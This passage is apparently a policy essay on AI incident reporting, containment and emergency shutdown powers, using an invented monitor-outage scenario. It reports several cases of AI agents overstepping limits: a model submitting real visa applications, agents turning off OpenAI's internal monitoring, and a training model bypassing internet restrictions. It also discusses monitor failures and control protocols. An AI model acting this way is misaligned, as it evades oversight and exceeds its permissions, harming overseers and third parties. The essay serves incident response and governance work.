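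Hoefer also describes an incident that the company did report. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. No state law would have required Anthropic to report the incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the year's breakouts has clearly met the states' definition.

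### Proposals to start the clock earlier

In November 2026, a panel of four experts appointed by Newsom recommended cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and making more kinds of incident reportable, according to CalMatters. The second change matters far more, because a 48-hour deadline alone would move the report to the emergency office in the invented theft from day 165 to day 152, still two days after the doctors' finding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on full incident reporting.

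GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, is more specific about which incidents to add. It recommends mandatory reports of *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would close the gap for unreleased models and cover the Hugging Face break-in without a dispute over whether the harm was serious enough. The brief also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, because an early report is of little use if the logs are gone by the time someone asks for them.

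"Near miss" needs a definition. The OECD counts an event as a serious AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" death or other listed harms. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, objects that the people on call may not be able to tell whether an event meets this test. During an attack on a water plant, for example, staff who know nothing about water plants can't easily judge what harm is plausible.

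Ortega proposes that, before releasing a model, a company write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened a claim would be an incident, and the company would have to report it immediately, or within 24 hours at the latest.

The invented company might have claimed that its monitoring would catch a customer who asked for help with a pathogen. That claim was false for the forty minutes the monitor was down, so the company would have to report by the next night, regardless of what crashed the monitor or who received the data. The engineer could work this out at three in the morning by reading a document, without knowing the cause.

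Nuclear regulation already works in a similar way. In one of Ortega's examples, a power company reported in 2024 that a plant's secondary containment, which helps keep radioactive material in after a meltdown, hadn't worked for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown, but the company had to report because a safeguard was missing. A safeguard is also missing when an AI monitor stops working.

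Ortega acknowledges some of the proposal's weaknesses. A company that has to report every weakened claim will want to make as few claims as it can, so the government would probably need to review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Ortega also doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. The number of reports depends on that threshold, since almost any odd result weakens a broad claim slightly. The proposal covers only models already released to the public, so it would miss the main Hugging Face model, just as Article 55 may.

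The US federal government has demanded that AI developers report incidents, but little law backs the demand. Fischer and Presta find no federal statute that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. "Immediately" is the shortest deadline anybody has proposed, but it has the same problem as the others until somebody specifies what event it runs from. If it runs from the moment a company is certain, the report might not be due until day 20.

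The voluntary federal practices published that month include channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the government. A control incident counts even if it affects no one outside the developer, so a company could report one before there was any harm. But the engineer can't yet tell whether an agent acted without instructions, so the channels would be more useful to her if companies could report the failed control without answering that question.

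A company can also call an agency when it has no duty to report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary briefings, in which a developer might tell an agency about a new threat or preliminary findings from its own tests. These briefings can happen early because they have fewer consequences. But the company chooses what to mention, and it has the most reason to stay silent about failures that would embarrass it.

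### What early notice costs

The case for early notice, whatever the cause, is that an authority can do things the company can't. It can ask whoever operates the receiving address to preserve the data, check whether another developer has reported a transfer to the same place, and warn hospitals to look out for unusual infections. These steps are more useful on day 2 than on day 151, and the authority can take them without knowing whether a thief, an agent or a software update was responsible.

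The direct costs of reporting are small. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a first notice takes $1,000 of staff time and that early warning would prevent 1 per cent of the $10 billion loss, or $100 million. By the break-even formula, the company should report if the chance that the danger is real is more than about 1 in 100,000. That threshold is 200 times lower than the one for switching off the model, so a suspicion can easily justify a phone call without justifying a shutdown.

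The $1,000 estimate for each notice covers only staff time and leaves out the more serious costs of leaks and lawsuits. If each notice also carries a 1 per cent chance of a leak that costs the company $1 million, the average cost of a notice rises to $11,000, and the threshold rises elevenfold. Reducing the chance of a leak would lower the threshold much more than shortening the form would.

Wei and Heim warn against setting reporting thresholds so low that reports overwhelm the agency staff who read them. They cite an estimate from medicine that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as events that do harm. The Next Web counted 36 people in the EU's AI enforcement unit. If companies reported to it all of the roughly 30,000 events that developers and researchers were investigating in September, each person would receive about 830 reports. Reading them at an hour each would take about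 five months of full-time work.

Vague thresholds reduce the number of reports, but they let companies decide for themselves what counts, which can be worse than having too many reports. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers, faced with unclear rules on which documents about defects they had to hand over, denied that problems were related to safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for those same problems.

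Exemptions that depend on a technical detail can have the same effect. Some states used to excuse companies from reporting stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. A study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. The engineer's transfer was also encrypted, and an AI law with a similar exemption would let her company leave it unreported.

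A better way to limit the number of reports is to require early notice only for a short list of observable events involving a dangerous model. The list could include a safety monitor stopping for more than a few minutes, or a data transfer to an unregistered address that is large enough to contain the model's weights. Most of the 30,000 events would not be on the list. Companies could still log these and report them in batches, which is good enough for learning from near misses.

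First reports will often be wrong, and a company will have less to retract if its notice keeps to what it has observed. In July, Hugging Face blamed an unknown attacker and was mistaken about who was behind the agents, but it described the intrusion accurately, and its customers could act on that. The water-pump report in Illinois did more harm because officials announced a foreign intrusion as fact.

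All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that reports "a possible backup" on day 1 and a theft on day 3 should qualify for this exemption if it thought a backup was possible when it made the first report.

Leaks are harder to prevent, and they may expose a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and their annual public summaries will contain only anonymised, combined information. California's portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers. These rules stop journalists from getting reports through records requests, but an official could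 still leak one, as somebody did with the water-pump report in 2011. The company can reduce the damage from a leak by leaving how the weakness works out of its first notice, since the authority rarely needs that detail on the first night.

Legal exposure may be the strongest reason for companies to delay. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. California's complaint against OpenAI already uses the number of incidents that the state alleges the company admitted to investigators. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. They also warn that companies afraid of litigation may keep fewer records, which would be especially harmful for AI, where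 transcripts are often the only way to find the cause of a failure.

Lawmakers can reduce this fear without excusing the failure. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. New York's law lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. GovAI recommends stronger protections, known as safe harbours, which raise the separate question of what a company should have to do to qualify.

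### Reporting in stages

Many of these drawbacks come from using one report for two purposes. Authorities need a few facts quickly to limit the damage, but they also need a reliable explanation to prevent a repeat, and that may take months. With staged reports, the company sends what it knows at once and adds the rest as it learns more. Wei and Heim think this may suit serious AI incidents, because officials can decide whether to respond while the company continues to investigate.

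The EU code has the most detailed version. The first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved, the events leading up to the incident, and what the company has done or wants the authorities to do. The company doesn't have to include a root-cause analysis yet, and it records what other information is missing. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the code applied to the Hugging Face break-in, the first report would have been due by 25 July and an update by 22 August.

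The American laws are weaker on this point. A developer in California, New York or Illinois "may" amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. It could report a crashed monitor, discover two weeks later that an agent had stopped the monitor on purpose, and leave the original report unchanged. All three states also require the first report to explain why the incident qualifies, when the developer knows least about the cause.

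The engineer could fit a workable first notice on one page. In it, the engineer would give the basic facts of the gap and the transfer, and report that the company has blocked the address, saved the logs and hasn't ruled out a fault, a theft or an agent acting on its own. The engineer would also ask for help reaching the operator of the address.

If the storage provider confirms the backup on day 3, the second report needs only one sentence, but if the provider denies it, the authority has already had two days to look for the data.

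Staged reporting doesn't reduce the number of reports, so it works only with a narrow trigger. It also lets a reluctant company comply without being useful, by sending a first notice with little detail and then a series of updates saying only that it is still investigating. The AI Office's complaint about OpenAI's disclosure suggests that an authority must be able to request more information and set a deadline for the answer.

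Somebody also has to read the first notice when it arrives. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took five days to reach the people who deal with cyberattacks. New York will require each large developer to name three people officials can contact. Ortega proposes that the agency also name contacts for developers and staff a phone line around the clock.

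## What to stop or isolate before the cause is known

The engineer will have to decide what to stop before an official reads the company's first notice. Her options differ greatly in how much they disrupt, how easily the company can undo them, and which possible causes they address.

| Measure | Cost, and how to undo it | If a fault is to blame | If a person is to blame | If an agent acted on its own |
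|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Staff time; stop at will | Shows whether the fault recurs | May reveal a second attempt | May reveal what the agent is doing, if it can't reach the monitor |
| Limit how fast anyone can use the model | Slower service; minutes | Helps only with an overload | Slows a customer seeking a recipe | Slows the agent |
| Cancel passwords and keys | Hours of disruption while staff issue new ones | No help | Locks out a thief with a stolen password | Cuts the agent off from its tools |
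| Cut the machines that store the weights off from outside networks | Backups and updates stop; minutes | Stops a misdirected backup | Stops further copying | Stops the agent from sending more out |
| Suspend risky features, such as advanced biology | Some customers can't work; minutes | Helps only if the feature is faulty | Stops misuse by customers | Stops agents that need the feature |
| Pause a training run | Expensive computers sit idle; staff resume from a saved copy | Limits damage to the model | Helps only against tampering with training | Stops a model that misbehaves in training |
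| Shut the model down | Every customer loses the service; hours or days | Helps only if the fault is doing harm | Stops customers, but not a stolen copy | Stops every copy on the company's own servers |

She should first cut off the machines that store the weights, because this helps under every explanation. This measure is in the middle of the table, whose rows run roughly from least to most disruptive. She shouldn't start at the top and move down only when a measure fails, because the least disruptive measure stops nothing and the most disruptive does little against a thief who has already taken the weights. The servers that answer customers also hold a copy. She can't cut those off without ending the service, but she can limit their traffic to ordinary replies. Saving the logs and starting a second monitor on a clean machine also help whatever the cause.

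According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in the May workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several tools and connected services. To cut off the agent's access, the engineer therefore needs a list of everything its account can reach, and the agent needs its own account. At OpenAI in July, many research jobs shared one credential, so cancelling it would have stopped all of them. TechRadar's columnist recommends giving each agent a separate, short-lived credential that the company can revoke.

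### Plans for partial shutdowns

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous: restrict particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove capabilities or features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The options short of shutdown matter because a developer who can only shut a model down will be slow to act.

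The framework works only if the developer controls access to the model, so it does not help with a stolen copy or a model that anyone can download. Customers must also have agreed beforehand that the developer may restrict their service. The consultancy RockCyber similarly argues that a company must authorise its own staff's containment steps in advance, because otherwise they will have to hold a meeting before they can act.

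O'Brien and colleagues were writing about models already on sale, but many of the agents in the 2026 incidents were still in training or testing, so there was no customer access to restrict. Two plans from 2025 fit those cases better. A report by Somani and colleagues for the research institute RAND treats loss of control as an emergency that governments and developers must detect, escalate and contain. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recommends limiting where developers deploy a system, what resources it can use and what it is permitted to do. Stix and colleagues think a disaster could start with either a model that has the wrong aims or a simple malfunction. These limits reduce the damage in both cases, so the engineer can cut an agent's permissions without knowing why it might be dangerous.

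Another RAND paper, by Vermeer (2025), examined what governments could do if an AI system had already spread around the world. The options were to destroy electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, shut down the internet, or release other AI systems to hunt the first one. Vermeer found that none could be relied on, and that the first two would do enormous damage. These findings suggest that it is better to use less disruptive containment measures on the first night.

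### What the agencies recommend

The most detailed official advice on stopping agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, from NIST, the NSA and CISA in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies had in mind mainly unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, though companies that deploy agents may use the advice too. In the invented case, the advice clearly fits the company's internal agents but fits the customer service less well.

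When an agent does something it shouldn't, the operator's software should automatically stop that run and pause similar agents, as the National Law Review describes. Staff then check whether those agents took part or the same control has failed for them too. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that whether to suspend similar agents depends on how severe the incident is. The operator also rebuilds whatever the agent compromised and removes anything it left behind to get back in.

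The agencies advise treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that monitors the agent, so the engineer should not paste a suspicious transcript into an AI assistant that can access her files.

Under the practices, a monitor outage is grounds for shutdown, as are control failures, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Developers usually justify running a risky agent by arguing that its restrictions will hold and that monitoring will catch the agent if they don't. Without the monitor, the second part of that argument no longer applies.

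The monitoring outage may also be part of the incident. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI found its agents had done this to an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and that the company didn't yet have "a satisfying explanation". Even if the outage is unrelated, investigators may never be able to reconstruct what happened while the monitor was down. Stopping after two minutes instead of forty would have left the engineer with much less to reconstruct.

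The practical objection is that monitors crash. If a monitor is down 1 per cent of the time, a company that stops for every outage would lose over seven hours a month. The agencies suggest using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, according to Clubic. If two monitors are each down 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, the company could stop only when both are down, about four minutes a month. But one bad update or one capable agent could disable both, so they need separate machines and update schedules.

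Before restarting, operators check their safeguards, fix or report the weaknesses the agent exploited, and record the risks they still accept. If the incident happened during training, they must also avoid teaching the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better. This is hard to guarantee because a penalty can teach the model to be honest or to conceal what it does.

Restarting can also cause failures. OpenAI has described an outage that began after an automatic cut-off paused some of the software that assigns computers to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many of the model-serving systems out of service. The engineer should clear any queued work before she lifts a pause, and bring systems back a few at a time.

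### Two and a half hours in September

The incident of 20 September 2026, when OpenAI's automatic kill switch failed, shows how long a stop can take even when the monitor works. During training, the model was supposed to find information about a person who had written a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it turned to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the model checked the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

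A person acknowledged the alert within about 18 minutes, but when the run didn't stop automatically, staff were confused about whether anyone should stop it. Engineers took another two and a half hours to end it by hand. Nearly 90 per cent of the delay therefore came after a person knew about the alert, and instant detection would have saved only 15 minutes.

The confusion is at least as instructive as the broken switch. Staff who expect software to stop a dangerous run may assume that a run isn't dangerous if the software doesn't stop it. A written rule could prevent this by requiring whoever acknowledged such an alert to stop the run if it is still going five minutes after the alert, without first working out why the software didn't. Under that rule, somebody would have stopped the September run in under half an hour.

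Even that may be too slow. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond. OpenAI wrote in August that safeguards need to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". An automatic stop is the only realistic way to respond that quickly, but companies have to test it regularly.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the incident was the first unauthorised internet access the company had reported since it announced stronger security in August. OpenAI considered it much less severe than some earlier incidents, but the wide pause was reasonable because if one model gets past newly strengthened controls, any other model behind the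 same controls might too. The research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend. If so, stopping only the run that set off the alert would have missed that agent.

OpenAI's previous pause was narrower. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller runs continued. After the September incident, it also abandoned training the model involved, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

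### When patients depend on the model

Pausing a training run delays the developer's work and costs it money, but nobody's medical treatment depends on the run. If several hundred hospitals use the invented company's model at night to read scans and flag dangerous test results, switching it off during those hours could kill people.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, give some idea of the danger of a shutdown. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) estimated that such attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which analyses blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed. A planned shutdown with some warning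 should do less harm than an attack, but the engineer can't give much warning.

Utilities have had to make the same choice. On 7 May 2021 an employee at Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a computer. The company didn't know whether the attackers could reach the systems that ran the pipeline, so within about an hour it had shut down all 5,500 miles. It later found no evidence that they had reached those systems. Shutting down was defensible given what the company knew at six that morning, but the pipeline was closed for five days and thousands of petrol stations ran dry.

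A company can often avoid the choice between stopping and carrying on by running the model in a reduced mode. It could keep serving hospitals on an approved list while it turns off tool use, advanced biology and new accounts. To compare the options, suppose that a disaster would kill 750 people. A sudden shutdown would kill ten patients in a night, or one if the hospitals had a good fallback. The reduced mode would cost half a life on average and prevent 95 per cent of the danger. (All of these figures are invented.)

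| What the company does | Expected deaths if the chance of danger is 0.9% | Expected deaths if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything running | About 7 | 375 |
| Runs in reduced mode | About 0.8 | About 19 |
| Shuts down, with no fallback | 10 | 10 |
| Shuts down, with a fallback | 1 | 1 |

At the lower probability, the reduced mode is best, and shutting down without a fallback is worse than doing nothing. Having a fallback lowers the chance of danger above which a full shutdown becomes the better choice from about 25 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. The developer can therefore act on a weak suspicion much more easily if the hospital can manage without the model for a night.

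The least certain assumption is that the reduced mode prevents 95 per cent of the danger. The company that lost its monitor also has to enforce the restrictions, and whoever or whatever disabled the monitor may be able to get round them too. Returning to an older version of the model may not help either, since it could share the flaw. But even if the reduced mode prevented only half the danger, it would lead to about four expected deaths at the lower probability, still fewer than leaving everything on or shutting down unprepared.

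Before an incident, hospitals need a contract with a second supplier, staff who have practised working without the model, and enough capacity for everyone to switch at once. If 400 hospitals name the same second supplier and it has room for 50, the other 350 have no fallback. The second supplier's model should also come from a different developer.

Human skill may fade as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop, but a hospital shouldn't assume that its staff can work as well without AI as they did before it was introduced.

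The White House's AI Action Plan calls for "prudent planning" to limit the effect of AI failures on critical services, as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA advises infrastructure operators preparing for attacks during a conflict to identify their most critical customers, plan to run safely while cut off from outside connections "for weeks to months", and practise replacing systems. A hospital could plan for the loss of its AI supplier in much the same way.

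Fallbacks cost money and sit idle most of the time. The guidance on agents that CISA (2026) released in May with agencies from four other countries still puts resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency, as quoted by TinyFish. The guidance is only advice, and a hospital short of nurses may find it hard to follow.

### Stopping quickly without losing the evidence

Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only record of what an agent was doing. The internet standards document *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) advises collecting the most short-lived evidence first, starting with memory and the list of running programs, then temporary files, then disks. It advises against shutting a machine down until this is finished.

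The engineer can't always wait that long. If the transfer sent out a one-terabyte model over forty minutes, it moved 25 gigabytes a minute. If it were still running, another quarter of the model would leave during ten minutes spent copying memory. She should first cut the network connection, which leaves the memory intact, and then freeze the machines and copy their contents. Freezing a machine needn't take long, because most agents run on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that staff can suspend with their memory saved.

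Disconnecting carries a small risk too. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the guide by Nelson and colleagues replaced, describes malicious programs that regularly check their connection and wipe the disk if the check fails. This is a good reason to keep logs on a separate system, but not to let a possible theft continue.

The agencies want operators to keep the weights, copies saved during training, the surrounding software, network logs, and records of blocked actions, which show what an agent tried to do. But a preserved copy of a dangerous model could be stolen, and a stored conversation may contain a customer's medical history. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these demands with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident. Otherwise, automatic deletion may destroy the evidence before the lawyers agree on what to do with it.

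### Whether to let an intruder notice

Some security advice is the opposite of what an engineer would naturally do. In September 2020 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, which lists among the common mistakes acting too early to block an intruder's network addresses or reset passwords. An intruder who notices that one way in has been closed will use another, and the defenders will lose track of him.

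That advice makes sense when a spy has been reading a company's email for months, because another week of spying does limited harm and the company may use it to find every account he controls. It makes much less sense when an hour could be enough to copy a biology model. NIST's 2012 guide also warns that delaying containment is dangerous, because the attacker may spread to other systems and the company may be liable for allowing it.

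The engineer can reduce the conflict by handling the weights differently from the rest of the network. She immediately blocks any route by which the weights could leave, even if a thief would notice. For the rest of the network, she spends an hour listing the suspicious accounts, then has colleagues cancel all their credentials at the same time so that the thief can't move from one account to another. She phones people instead of using the company's chat system, which an intruder or an agent might be reading. Because the monitor has crashed, she can explain the disruption by saying "We are dealing with a technical problem", which sounds routine, is true under all four explanations and reveals little.

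If an agent is responsible, there is much less to gain by waiting. The agent runs on the company's own servers, so staff can stop it outright and still have its transcripts. Watching it longer makes sense only if they suspect it has a copy or a helper elsewhere.

### The invented night, hour by hour

Suppose the monitor fails at 2:10 and comes back at 2:50. Under a strict shutdown policy, software would have paused the agents at 2:12. If an agent was sending out the weights at a steady rate, about 95 per cent of them would have stayed inside. The company in this case has no such policy, so the agents keep running until the engineer sees the transfer at 3:00.

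By 3:10 she has disconnected the machines that store the weights from outside networks and copied the logs to a place the agents can't reach. She phones a colleague who isn't on the night shift. Together they freeze the agents' machines, preserving their memory, and start a second monitor.

At 3:30 they suspend the advanced biology features for all customers, because they can't tell what anyone asked during the gap. The hospitals keep their ordinary service. They call the storage provider and the authority, but only the authority answers. At 4:15, with the list of accounts ready, they cancel everybody's credentials.

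They soon find that an update crashed the monitor. That doesn't explain the transfer, so they leave everything as it is. They spend the next few hours reading the agents' transcripts, using another developer's model for the first pass and checking the important passages themselves.

The storage provider opens at nine. If it confirms the backup, staff can reconnect the machines, restore the biology features and restart the agents a few at a time. If it denies having received anything, they should keep the agents frozen and search every system the agents or a thief could have reached. They should shut down the whole model only if they find signs that somebody or something else controls the servers, or if the restrictions of the reduced mode are failing.

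If the provider doesn't answer for days, the company will have to keep its precautions in place. By the earlier calculation, taking the model fully offline for three weeks makes sense only if the chance of danger is above about 14 per cent. If the reduced mode costs a twentieth as much, or about $84 million, and prevents nearly as much of the loss, the company could justify three weeks of it at a chance of just under 1 per cent.

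## Who decides and when the default ends

The invented company has so far made every decision itself, from disconnecting its machines to judging when it can safely reconnect them. American developers are in much the same position. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits.

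### The company, the investigator and the agency

Nobody else can do the company's job on the first night, because its staff hold the transcripts, know which machines store the weights and can disconnect those machines in ten minutes. An official who took the engineer's call at half past three might need an hour just to learn what the monitor did.

Strangers would bear most of the harm from a disaster, so the company has reason to take too much risk, and the pressure to do so grows each day. By the third week, the reduced mode has cost about $84 million, customers are looking elsewhere, and a competitor may have released a better model. The people best placed to judge whether the danger has passed then have the most to gain from deciding that it has. They can also choose which explanation to pursue, and may favor a crashed update over an agent that deceived them because it is much less embarrassing.

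Developers don't always give in to this pressure. In September, OpenAI paused much more than the training run that had set off the alert. But no law required this, and the company could decide differently next time.

An independent investigator has less reason to prefer a particular answer but usually arrives late. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in 44 days after the company cut off the intruder, and they depended on OpenAI for access. Auditors who already work with a developer could start sooner. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

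Auditors also have an interest in pleasing the laboratories they assess. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Governor Newsom's expert panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would remove some of that pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the government could do the assessments itself. With only about five frontier laboratories to cover, that might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry.

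A government agency can act on behalf of the strangers a failure could harm, and it can compare reports from several companies, but its capacity is limited. The Institute for Security and Technology examines a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, before a model is released. Under the plan, the developer could release its model if CAISI hadn't finished by a deadline. Similarly, if an agency had to approve a restart by a fixed date, an understaffed one would end up approving restarts it had no time to examine.

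Officials may also be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a service that stayed offline a month too long. Or they may use the power for other purposes. In June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, four months after the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The legal basis was export control, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The suspension shows how quickly a government can take a model away, though not that anyone acted out of hostility. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks emergency shutdown powers are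 among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company they dislike.

The same party doesn't have to decide both when to stop and when to restart. Whoever is at the controls should be free to stop, because stopping has to be fast. If the engineer had to wait a day or two for permission to disconnect the machines, the weights would be gone. Restarting can usually wait that long, and the decision should be independent, so somebody without a financial stake should look at the evidence first.

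### California's emergency orders

California may soon give its officials a say in the first decision. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). On 18 November 2026 he unveiled recommendations that go further by letting the state order a shutdown itself, according to Random Length News.

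The report is called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how an order would work:

- Officials could halt a model if they had "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.
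- The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime.
- Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that would remove the threat.
- They would have to withdraw a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed.
- The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

The developer would still be expected to act first. Al Bayan, a newspaper in Dubai, reports that the state would step in only when there was a grave danger and the company couldn't or wouldn't deal with it. Companies would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, and independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

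The first ground for an order would be hard to establish after an unexplained failure. The engineer's log proves that monitoring stopped for forty minutes and that a lot of data left the system. But if there is a 15 per cent chance of theft, and a much smaller chance that anybody will die as a result, the evidence of an imminent catastrophe is not compelling. Any catastrophe might also not be imminent, since a thief might need months to do anything with a biology model.

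The second ground is more promising, because evidence of a risk can be compelling even when the harm is unlikely. A doctor can be quite sure that a patient has a one-in-fifty chance of a stroke. If a court accepted a small but real chance of losing control as a "serious risk", the dark monitor and a few suspicious lines in an agent's transcript might be enough. If it took the phrase to mean that loss of control was more likely than not, officials could rarely use the power before investigators had finished. Legislators could replace "compelling" with a weaker word such as "credible", but specifying how likely the harm has to be would help more.

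The requirement to use the least restrictive measures would also limit what officials could order. The engineer has already disconnected the storage machines, frozen the agents and suspended advanced biology, so officials would have little left to order on the first night. Their power to give orders would matter more in the third week, if the company wanted to restart and they disagreed. But after three quiet weeks, it would be harder to argue that the danger was imminent. According to Al Bayan, the report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

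The recommendations have no legal force. The legislature would have to pass them, and its members return to Sacramento on 7 December.

### The powers in the federal bills

None of the three main bills before Congress has become law. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, to be the strongest. Two other proposals would assign the decision differently. One would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The other, a draft circulated by Anthropic, would allow only a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA.

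| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | In an emergency, or before release if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | After an incident outside structured testing |
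| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | When there is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

Licensing a model before release, as in MONITOR, won't help much if the model loses its monitor when it is already on sale, unless the regulator can also suspend the licence. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies, so an informed outsider might be in the building when something went wrong. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

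Applying the AI Kill Switch Act requires knowing an incident's cause, or at least its setting. The bill covers only systems offered to other parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The engineer couldn't tell whether the bill applied either if one of the agents running on the night of her incident was taking part in a test, until she knew which agent, if any, had sent the data.

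The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure, and its July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)) fits an unexplained failure better than California's proposal does. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so the catastrophe itself doesn't have to be close. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. The order can apply to only part of what the developer does with a model, such as its internal use of agents.

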